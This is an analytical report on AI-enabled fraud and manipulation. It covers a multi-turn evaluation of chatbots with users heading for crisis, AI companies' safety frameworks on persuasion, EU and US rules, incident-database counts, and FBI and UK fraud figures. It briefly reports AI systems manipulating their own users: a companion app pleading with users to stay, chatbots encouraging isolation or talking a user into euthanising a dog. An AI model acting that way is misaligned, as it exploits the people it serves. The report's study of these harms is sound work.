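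The method is more realistic than single questions, but it is less interactive than it looks because GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance. If a model gave Mia excellent advice at the second stage, she would still get worse at the third. The test can therefore measure how a model responds to someone who is deteriorating, but it can't show that the model caused the deterioration or could have prevented it.

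Second, the researchers had GPT-5-mini judge each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so that a model's previous replies would not affect the verdict on the current one. But this method would miss compositional harm, in which a friendly remark does damage only when repeated.

The judge received a description of the scenario, including the harm that was supposed to follow, which could help it detect a subtle danger or make a harmless reply look sinister. Its verdicts also seem inconsistent. In one homicide scenario it rated the reply "I can't help with that" as neutral, although it had marked hundreds of similar refusals as harmful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's model, and recommend checking its verdicts against those of clinicians. They don't think bias explains the poor results of the other three models.

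The 37% is not a rate of harm among real users, because every scenario describes someone heading for a crisis. It is not a rate of manipulation either, since missing a warning sign or refusing to talk can hurt someone without exploiting them. None of the 18 cases involved a scam, but the study shows that developers could build tests from reported incidents at modest cost, and nothing obvious prevents them from doing the same for fraud. A tester could start with a fake bail call and see how much of the script, the cloned voice and the follow-up each system would supply.

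### OpenAI's treatment of persuasion

A test matters more if a bad result has consequences. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for AI abilities that could create new risks of severe harm. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and graded each from low to critical. At that time, the company said it would not release a model rated above medium risk, Fortune (2025) reported.

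The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three and left out persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead deal with persuasion by using its Model Spec (a document that describes how its models should behave), restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse of its products.

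The criteria in OpenAI's updated risk framework suggest why it might exclude cloned-voice scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A cloned-voice scam is plausible, and researchers can measure parts of it. But this kind of scam isn't new, because criminals made fake bail calls before voice cloning. One family's loss is also less severe than a biological attack, and it isn't always irreversible, since police sometimes recover the money.

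These criteria make sense for a policy about catastrophes, but they exclude harms that are old, common and moderate in each case, even though such harms can be very large in total. A company that uses these criteria needs another process for fraud, and the quality of that process matters more than whether the catastrophe policy includes fraud.

Fortune reported that some experts praised the clearer categories in the 2025 version while others raised concerns. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects strongly to the removal of persuasion. It also criticises defending only against threats that a company can describe in detail, though mainly when discussing models that could copy themselves. That criticism applies less well to fraud, because the details are already familiar from police reports.

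The UK AI Security Institute kept measuring models' persuasive capabilities after OpenAI stopped tying them to a release threshold. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an increase in these capabilities and adds that more than one in three UK citizens have turned to AI for social contact or emotional support.

OpenAI restored manipulation to its published policies in May 2026, for legal reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation as a key risk, along with cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

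The threshold in the new document may be far above ordinary fraud. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a systemic risk means a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Even if stolen money counts as damage, it would take about 39 losses the size of Arup's, or some 67,000 the size of Brightwell's, to reach $1 billion. Those would normally be separate incidents, so a wave of scams could cost more than $1 billion without any one of them meeting the threshold.

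In August 2026, a risk category tracked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contributed to a pause in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and tightened security around its research, partly because of a separate security incident. The framework had no threshold for persuasion that could have led to a similar pause. OpenAI said it would revise the framework again, and the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security.

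### Other companies and the law

In September 2025, Google DeepMind took the opposite course from OpenAI and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Anthropic's policy in mid-2025 set thresholds for other dangers, such as biological weapons, but none for fraud or manipulation. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered fraud only on a catastrophic scale. Its catastrophic cyber outcomes include widespread economic damage to people or companies through scalable fraud and scams.

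The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has made manipulation harder to leave out. It lists the same four risks as OpenAI's 2026 document. The *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), hosted by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how such a policy works. The developer defines capability tiers for each of the four risks, states what safeguards each tier requires, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and reassesses the risk.

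But in the Code, "harmful manipulation" means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. An AI-run propaganda campaign would easily fit this definition. The companion app that begs one user to stay would fit poorly, unless the company could show, or a regulator suspected, that it was distorting the behaviour of a great many people.

The cost of testing also leads testers to focus on the most capable models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends reserving the more rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget when testing for biological weapons risks, but it is less suitable for fraud, because a small model that only copies voices could be very useful to a scammer.

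Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closer to covering everyday cases. It prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone.

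The main obstacle is showing significant harm. The extra 26 seconds that users spent with the pleading companion would hardly qualify, but serious dependence in a teenager might. The wording could also cover a chatbot that impersonates a relative to obtain money. But another prohibition is unlikely to deter someone already prepared to commit fraud, and the company behind the chatbot may not know what that person is doing.

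In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, issued voluntary guidance called the generative AI profile. It mentions phishing as an information security risk, and users' over-reliance and emotional entanglement as risks in how people relate to AI.

The table compares the main documents. "No category" means that a document has no separate category for fraud, though a broader category may include some scams.

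| Document | Fraud | Manipulation | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | No category | Persuasion | Graded from low to critical | No release above medium risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | No category | Handled elsewhere | No persuasion threshold | Left to the Model Spec, political-use limits and misuse investigations |
| OpenAI, 2026 legal framework | No category | Yes | Risk assessment | Safeguards to reduce the risk |
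| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No category | Yes, at severe scale | Assessment against a threshold | Safety review before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, at catastrophic scale | No threshold | Assessment against a threshold | No release at high risk |
| EU Code of Practice | No category | Yes, mainly at large scale | Risk assessment | Release only if the risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Deception may cover some | Yes, with significant harm | No specific test | Ban and fines |
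| NIST profile, 2024 | Phishing | Over-reliance and emotional entanglement | Suggested | None |

Manipulation is better established than fraud in most of these frameworks, with Meta's as the main exception. The model cards show the reverse pattern, with the category containing fraud mentioned about four times as often as overreliance and loss of agency. But "manipulation" means different things in the two kinds of document. In the frameworks it mostly means mass influence by people who misuse a model, so their coverage is little guide to whether companies test for exploitation of their own users. Strauss and colleagues found that system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, acknowledged the risk of persuasion without describing safeguards to match.

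### Should fraud have a release threshold?

OpenAI's decision about persuasion suggests a general reply to the charge of neglect, which is that companies should deal with fraud through usage policies and account monitoring. A company can forbid scams, look for accounts that run them, and close those accounts. On this view, the absence of fraud from most release thresholds does not show that companies neglect it.

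This is a good reply for ordinary scam messages. Almost any capable chatbot can write a polite email about an unpaid invoice. If that ability were the threshold, every new model would cross it, and the company would have to withhold them all or ignore the result. Meta's threshold avoids this problem because it concerns fraud on a far larger scale, so it does little about ordinary scams. Monitoring can also use the pattern of an account's requests, which is not available in tests before release. A company can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but it cannot easily undo the publication of a dangerous biological method.

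A release condition for fraud is easier to justify for systems that do one risky thing very well. A voice-cloning company, for example, can decide before launch whether to require proof of the speaker's consent, and testers can check whether the requirement works. Making release depend on that check would not restrict ordinary uses of generative AI such as writing emails.

It also assumes that the developer can see the accounts, which is not the case for open models such as Gemma. Even when a model is closed, other companies often build products on it. Strauss and colleagues point out that those products may lack the safeguards in the developer's own app. They found little or no published research on how widely or how well such companies add their own. When they wrote, Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, covered only users of Anthropic's app, not business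 customers who used the model through its API.

Account monitoring works particularly poorly against manipulation by the system. Investigators look for users who break the rules, but a user has broken no rule when a chatbot encourages them to withdraw from friends. Of the three measures OpenAI listed for persuasion, the limits on political use and the misuse investigations target users, and only the Model Spec covers the model's own conduct. Tests are needed to show whether the model follows it, preferably over long conversations and with vulnerable users in mind.

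Companies may well run such tests and catch many fraudsters without publishing much about either. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, and this defence depends on that work. The small number doesn't prove that companies do little of it, since they have good reasons not to tell criminals how they detect them, but it does make the defence hard for outsiders to check.

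Banks face the same conflict between secrecy and accountability. American law requires them to report suspicious transactions to the government, protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith, and keeps the reports confidential. Strauss and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI companies. Verified academics would see limited samples of records from deployed systems, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Regulators could then find out how many scam accounts a company had missed, which they can't learn from a release threshold or a usage policy.

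## How often incident databases record fraud and manipulation

Most public tallies of AI harm start from news stories, because outsiders cannot count the scam accounts that AI companies close. Rao and colleagues used one such tally and found that fraud and related harms made up 15% of incidents. Most later counts give higher figures, and fraud's share has been rising for several years. Few recorded incidents involve an AI system manipulating its own user. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing how an event gets into a database.

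### From news story to entry

Suppose a television station reports that a woman sent money to a caller who sounded like her daughter. A reader submits the story to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether it meets the database's definition of an incident. If the database already has an entry for the event, the editor adds the story to it; otherwise, the event gets a new number. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports.

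Journalists cover only some incidents, and only part of their coverage reaches the database, according to Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, cited in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026).

The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 at the end of July. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, relies on human editors and defines an incident as a "sudden" event.

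The OECD's list is about eleven times as long, but it doesn't contain proportionally more harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three collections, kept only the OECD records that described a harm that had occurred and to which AI had contributed, and then removed duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 from the OECD and 2,872 from the other two.

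### Two readers and 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) went through the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two researchers coded these by hand, noting whom each incident harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that seemed to contribute. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

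Failures in how people used the system appeared in 301 incidents (60%). Failures in development and evaluation appeared in 118, design failures in 112, and release failures, such as not explaining a model's limitations, in nine. Malicious use was the most common single failure, appearing in 198 incidents (40%), and the most common for every kind of output except text. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, appeared in 56.

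"Malicious use" in this count includes disinformation, defamation, sexual imagery and security threats as well as fraud. The recorded harms give a better idea of fraud's share. Financial or earnings loss appears in 52 incidents (10%) and impersonation or identity theft in 108 (22%). Some incidents probably belong to both groups, such as those in which a scammer poses as an executive to obtain a transfer. Other impersonation incidents involve a fake recording that only embarrasses its subject. The share of fraud for money is therefore probably much closer to 10% than to 40%.

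Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, and that harm came mostly from how somebody else used it. This fits the argument that testing a model alone misses much of the harm, and Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Hallucination was the failure most often linked to harm to users, and tests at the capability layer can detect it.

Manipulation by the system barely appears. The researchers recorded "coercion/manipulation" in four incidents, addiction in one and over-reliance in one. Almost all of the 178 incidents in the largest category of harm, "autonomy", involve impersonation or people losing rights over their work or likeness, rather than manipulation by the system.

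When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. They also recorded only the two most severe harms in each incident, so lesser harms may be missing from the data.

### Why an earlier count found the opposite

Velázquez and colleagues (2024) had language models classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Most were not malicious, and the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system.

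Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. When a driver-assistance system fails, the driver is most obviously at risk. A deepfake generator can work as its user intends and harm someone who has never heard of it. Hutiri and colleagues also found that most harm from speech generators fell on people other than the user.

The kinds of systems in the news have changed too. Booth reports that self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most often cited systems before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. A count that includes many older incidents will therefore contain a smaller share of fraud, even if every incident is classified correctly.

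Definitions could also explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues count someone as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. A pedestrian whose face a police camera scans is an outsider under that rule, but under a looser rule, the pedestrian might count as having interacted with the camera.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 200 misuse incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024 to find out what tactics people used. Because it covered only misuse, it cannot show how common misuse was compared with other AI harms. Its count is also now mostly of historical interest, since the AI Incident Database has recently been adding more than 200 entries of all kinds every six months.

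### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into the Repository's domains. In the earlier version, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, malicious actors accounted for 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, and 329 of these were in sub-domain 4.3. The share of 4.3 among all incidents follows:

426 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1,217 incidents in total

329 ÷ 1,217 ≈ 27%

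That is almost twice the 15% that Rao and colleagues found in the same database in January 2025. Some of the increase is probably real, since malicious actors accounted for 57% of the tracker's incidents from 2025. But the earlier figure came from GPT-4o and the later one from a different classification system, so the two are not directly comparable.

A rough check suggests that the two systems classify older incidents differently. GPT-4o put about 195 of the first 869 incidents in the malicious domain. If the tracker had put the same number there, its other 231 malicious incidents would all be among the roughly 348 later entries. That would make 66% of the later entries malicious, compared with the 57% the tracker gives for 2025. The comparison is imperfect because editors keep adding old events, so the later entries aren't all incidents from 2025. Still, the tracker's model probably labels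 incidents as malicious more readily than GPT-4o did.

The tracker has since changed again, and the company Arcola AI now builds and runs the classifier. The MIT AI Risk Repository still reports that malicious actors are the largest domain and that the "vast majority" of those incidents belong to 4.3. But the share of incidents that would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act has fallen from 35% to 26%, or from about 425 incidents in the earlier version to about 420 among the first 1,618 entries. Either almost none of the 400 or so newer entries were high-risk or, as seems much more likely, the new classifier moved many older ones out of the category.

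The rise in 4.3 still appears after this change. The earlier timeline showed 4.3's share growing every year from 2022, and the MIT AI Risk Repository now reports growth in each year from 2021 to 2025. The earlier timeline also showed a rise in false or misleading information, but the current list of trends does not include that rise.

The Repository reports that its classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it recommends treating the patterns only as indicative.

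Allmendinger and colleagues attributed an even larger share of the incidents in their merged collection to malicious actors, 3,828 of 9,001 (43%). They used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify the incidents and compared its labels with a person's on 100 of them. The two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second, smaller Claude model also agreed closely on the type of risk, though two models from the same company may make some of the same mistakes.

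### The editor's own groups

The AI Incident Database also publishes a summary of its new entries every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 by theme, and Atherton had earlier sorted the 109 added from February to April the same way. Each entry appears in only one group, so readers can see how the total for fraud grows as the definition widens.

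| Group | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 (20%) | 27 (18%) |
| Scams, fraud and synthetic sexual imagery | 33 (30%) | 39 (26%) |
| The above, plus misuse of identity and privacy | 45 (41%) | 51 (34%) |
| Chatbots and risks such as self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 (8%) | 11 (7%) |

Sub-domain 4.3 is broader than the first row because it includes sexual deepfakes. It is narrower than the third row, which includes incidents in which robot vacuum cleaners exposed footage from inside people's homes. The second row is probably the closest match, and its figure is close to the tracker's 27%.

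The chatbot group is larger than the handful of cases that Li and colleagues found, but it covers much more than manipulation. In the summer batch, at least four of the eleven entries concern people who reportedly consulted ChatGPT about an attack or disposing of bodies. An entry in the spring batch concerns a chatbot that insulted a user who wanted help with code.

Atherton warns against treating these groups as measures of how often harm occurs. The entries depend partly on where people search for incidents. In the spring, Atherton searched news sources in the Balkans for incidents the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several dated from 2023 or 2024. In the summer, a search of local coverage in Kosovo produced at least 15 entries, nearly all of them political.

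One editor's choice of where to search reversed the trend in the share of scams. The share fell from 20% in the spring to 18% in the summer, but without the nine Balkan scams in the spring and the 15 Kosovo entries in the summer, it would have risen from 13% to 20%.

### The counts side by side

| Count | Incidents | Systems | Who sorted them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velázquez and colleagues | 639 | All AI | Language models | Mostly not malicious |
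| Rao and colleagues | 869 | All AI | GPT-4o | 22% malicious, 15% in 4.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Generative AI | Two researchers | 40% malicious |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, earlier tracker | About 1,217 | All AI | Language model | 35% malicious, about 27% in 4.3 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 | All AI | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% malicious |
| Atherton, May–July 2026 | 148 | All AI | Editor | 18% scams and fraud |

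These six results are not independent, since all except the last draw on several years of news and at least five use the AI Incident Database. The same fraud could therefore appear in most of them. The importance of malicious use doesn't depend on a single classifier, though, because two people who read the reports also found a great deal of it.

### Five Elon Musks and 5,000 investors

The number of entries in an incident database can differ from the number of victims. Paeth and colleagues explain that when a system harms many people in much the same way, editors can record each case separately or group them all under one heading. The choice often depends on how journalists reported the cases. A detailed story about one victim can support its own entry, while a story that combines many cases may lack the detail needed to separate them.

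Atherton's list of entries from November 2025 to January 2026 includes five about scams that used a fake Elon Musk. One of them describes a Florida couple who reportedly lost $45,000. Another entry covers deepfake investment advertisements that reportedly defrauded 5,000 people in Sweden of 500 million kronor. Counting entries would give the Musk scams five times the weight of the Swedish case.

Incident databases may overstate fraud's share compared with some other harms. Scams tend to have a named victim and a known loss, and local news tends to report them, so the same trick can produce a new entry each time it is reported in another town. Disinformation campaigns often involve thousands of posts, but Paeth and colleagues say editors sometimes have to record a whole campaign as one continuing incident.

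Chatbot harms raise the same problem on a larger scale. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual cases, three described safety tests in which no user was harmed, and three combined many cases. One of the combined entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

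Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how many conversations the entries represented. The estimate was still two for 2024, but between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025. The harm therefore grew sixfold if one counts entries and at least five-thousandfold if one counts conversations, though most of the increase in conversations comes from a few entries.

### What makes the news

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, expects the AI Incident Database to favour attention-grabbing incidents over dull ones, and so probably to overrepresent deliberate misuse. Li and colleagues make a similar point about impersonation with deepfakes, which are easy to explain and often involve someone famous. They add that technical failures may be underrepresented because companies have little reason to publicise problems they find during development.

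Many scams, like the one in Sharon Brightwell's case, also may not have involved AI. Most of the scam titles in the 2026 roundups contain the word "purported" or "reportedly", whereas nobody disputes that a robotaxi uses AI. The fraud count could therefore be too high. On the other hand, a deepfake that nobody recognises as one will never enter the database, however much money the victim loses. The counts also include failed attempts at fraud, such as one that impersonated the chief executive of the identity-verification company Veriff.

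Coverage is also uneven between countries. Mengesha and colleagues say that news-based databases favour dramatic events reported in English. The searches in Kosovo and its neighbours suggest how much such databases can miss, since local journalists had reported the incidents before anyone added them to a database.

Even when a scam is well reported, little may be known about the AI system behind it. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton's explanation is that reporters can see that a scam ran on Facebook, so Meta appears in the record, but they usually don't know what tool made the video. Allmendinger and colleagues could not identify a company that provided or deployed the AI in 1,706 of their 3,828 incidents involving malicious actors. Without that information, developers would struggle to learn from incidents involving their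 products.

When the company involved in an incident can be identified, its reports to investors offer another way to test whether fraud is neglected. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In 42% of incidents in sub-domain 4.3, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The figure for all incidents was 50%, so companies disclosed fraud slightly more often than AI risks overall.

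This is some evidence against a general neglect of fraud, but it covers fewer than a hundred fraud incidents. The standard is also generous, since a vague sentence about misuse can count as disclosure. Companies use the filings mainly to warn investors about costs to the company, so the filings are weak evidence of concern for the person who receives the fake call.

### Harm without a date

The databases are much worse at recording slow psychological harm. An incident is supposed to be an event, but someone who comes to depend on a chatbot over six months may not be harmed on any particular day. Hoffmann cites the effect of AI companions on human relationships as a harm that rarely appears as an individual incident. Li and colleagues suggest that addiction and isolation may fall largely on users, which could change their finding that outsiders suffer most.

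The rule has exceptions. One entry from early 2026 describes a person who customised ChatGPT as an "AI boyfriend", spent more than 20 hours a week with it, and grieved when its context window, the text it can process at once, was reset. Paeth and colleagues also say that their database accepts long-running harms and harms to society, although these are hard to compare with other incidents. But somebody has to notice the dependence and tell a reporter. People who are content with their AI companion are unlikely to do that, even if their friends are worried.

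A lawsuit can give incident databases an event to record for a slow harm, often long after the harm began. Michael Lines's conversation with ChatGPT took place in March 2025, but the database added it only between May and July 2026. Some of the apparent growth in chatbot harm may therefore come from lawyers and editors catching up on older cases. So the four cases of coercion or manipulation that Li and colleagues found are very weak evidence that manipulation is rare. The evidence that fraud is common is considerably better.

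### Reading the rise

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count combines. Their point can be written as a simple product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded.

If twice as many people use voice-cloning tools and reporters become one and a half times as likely to cover the resulting scams, the number of entries for these scams will triple, even though each use is no more dangerous than before. Fraud's share of all entries will rise if the product of usage, risk per use and likelihood of coverage grows faster for fraud than for other AI harms, whichever of the three factors is responsible.

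The number of recorded fraud cases has risen as well as their share of all incidents, so the larger share is not mainly due to other incidents becoming rarer. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have increased eightfold since 2022, while the total number of incidents grew by about 50% a year up to 2024.

The share of deepfake scams that reporters cover has probably changed over time, which would distort the trend in recorded incidents. If reporters had always covered one scam in a hundred, the count would be far too low but would still grow at the right rate. Atherton attributes part of the overall rise in incidents to greater media scrutiny of AI. The count could eventually understate growth instead, because reporters may stop covering a fraud that the database's own editor calls "a default business model".

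The rise is still good evidence that criminals now use generative AI much more than they did in 2021. Convincing tools were harder to obtain then, and reporting would have to change extraordinarily to produce an eightfold increase on its own. But the size of the increase does not measure how fast fraud is growing or show how many victims would have fallen for an ordinary scam. The rise also makes the gap between incidents and risk lists look wider than it did in January 2025, though some of that widening comes from how journalists, editors and classifiers handle incidents.

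To find out whether the risk to each person has changed, researchers need to estimate how many people encounter these scams, and they cannot do that from databases of news stories. For voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with surveys that ask people whether scammers have contacted them.

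## Complaints, loss figures and surveys

Incident databases can be used to measure how much recorded AI harm is fraud. Measuring how much fraud involves AI requires a count of all fraud, which police and consumer agencies compile from complaints. In the United States, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 2.2% of internet crime complaints in 2025 and 4.3% of the money lost. The British share is far lower, probably because the police count differently. Both countries' figures depend on victims recognising that AI was involved, which they often can't do.

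### Where the $893 million comes from

News reports often put American losses to AI scams at $893 million. The number comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects complaints from the public online. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with total losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893,346,472, had the label "AI Related". The shares are therefore:

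22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 ≈ 2.2% of complaints

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million ≈ 4.3% of losses

This was the first time the FBI's annual report gave losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

IC3's "AI Related" label is quite loose. IC3 gives a complaint a crime type, such as investment fraud, and can add a "descriptor" for the tool or medium involved. The "AI Related" descriptor means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI. A woman's complaint that the caller must have cloned her daughter's voice would qualify. Taken literally, the definition would also cover a complaint from a man who lost his savings to a fake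 company that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if people wrote the whole sales pitch.

The AI-related label also covers crimes other than fraud, including 763 complaints of harassment or stalking. The FBI puts losses to "cyber-enabled fraud" at $17.697 billion. Even if all AI-related losses came from such fraud, they would make up about 5% of that total.

Most of the money went to investment scams, as this comparison of the main types of fraud shows.

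| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

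The shares for individual crimes may be slightly too low because the FBI's AI table lists no crime type for about 40% of the AI-related complaints and 11% of the losses. The types it does list add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so these averages don't show that AI doubles the loss from a scam. Investment scams cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 where the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall.

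The frauds that get the most press coverage account for little of the AI-related losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million, about 0.6% of those losses, to "distress" scams such as the call to Sharon Brightwell. The category closest to the Arup fraud is business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into transferring money. A single US loss the size of Arup's would almost double that category's AI-related losses.

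### How much of the increase could be AI?

Losses reported to IC3 rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an increase of about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the losses reported as AI-related would have occurred without AI, and there were no such losses in 2024, AI would account for only about a fifth of the increase. Both assumptions greatly overstate AI's role. AI could account for most of the increase only if many victims didn't notice or mention it.

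The FBI recorded less than $1 billion in losses from AI-powered scams for 2025, so a headline such as Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen's *AI-powered scams cost Americans billions* (2026) must rest on a similar assumption or count several years of losses.

Even a few per cent of all fraud losses is a lot of money. General AI risk frameworks mention cyberattacks more often than fraud, but the FBI recorded only about $32 million in losses to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. That figure understates the cost of ransomware because it leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss amount. Still, the comparison suggests that AI-related fraud is too costly to leave out of a general risk list, even if AI plays a part in only 5 per cent of fraud losses.

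### Britain's 956 reports

The City of London Police (2026), who lead on fraud nationally, count reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. They counted 193 in the year to March 2025 and 956 in the following year, an increase of 395%. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was the largest category, and victims often described AI-generated videos in which a trusted public figure seemed to endorse an investment.

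The percentage has been quoted more widely than the counts behind it. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, warned that scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year. This is very probably the police figure. The headline of Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) applies the increase to investment scams, though the police count also covers other kinds of fraud.

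The increase amounts to 763 reports, in a system that receives hundreds of thousands. Detective Superintendent Carly Humphreys reported that Action Fraud, the national reporting service at the time, recorded 147,481 reports in the first quarter of 2025–26. If the other three quarters were similar, the year's total would be about 590,000, and the AI share would be

956 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 0.16%.

The best available comparison for losses is with investment fraud, through which criminals took £879.8 million in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). Even if the whole £9.6 million came from investment fraud, it would be only 1.1% of that sum. This percentage is rough because the two periods overlap by nine months. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) estimates that fraud cost the economy £14.4 billion in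 2023–24, but dividing reported losses by an estimate for the whole economy would be misleading.

The American share of complaints is about 14 times the British share of reports, probably because the FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI, while the British police count only victims who named it as a factor. Criminals are unlikely to use AI 14 times as often against Americans. The rise within Britain could also partly reflect a change in recording, because a new service, Report Fraud, replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. People also hear much more about deepfakes than they did two years ago, so more of them may suspect one.

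Other official totals do not count AI-related fraud separately. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress that consumers had submitted 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC says these losses were a record, about 25% higher than the year before. Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies.

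An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* pointed out that reported losses are only a fraction of actual ones. Underreporting affects the totals more than AI's share of them. If victims of AI scams are as likely to complain as other scam victims, AI's share of complaints is the same however many people don't report.

### Victims who can't tell

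One victim told the City of London Police that they had invested in a scheme after seeing a video on social media of a celebrity promoting it. They saw apparent profits on a trading platform and were encouraged to put in more money. They only later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated. Without those warnings, the loss would probably have been recorded as ordinary investment fraud.

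AI-generated text is even harder to recognise. The FBI says that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of apparently different conversations, but the person reading the messages can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. Some people don't know how the scam reached them either. When Consumer Reports asked Americans where their most recent scam attempt or cyberattack began, 21% weren't sure.

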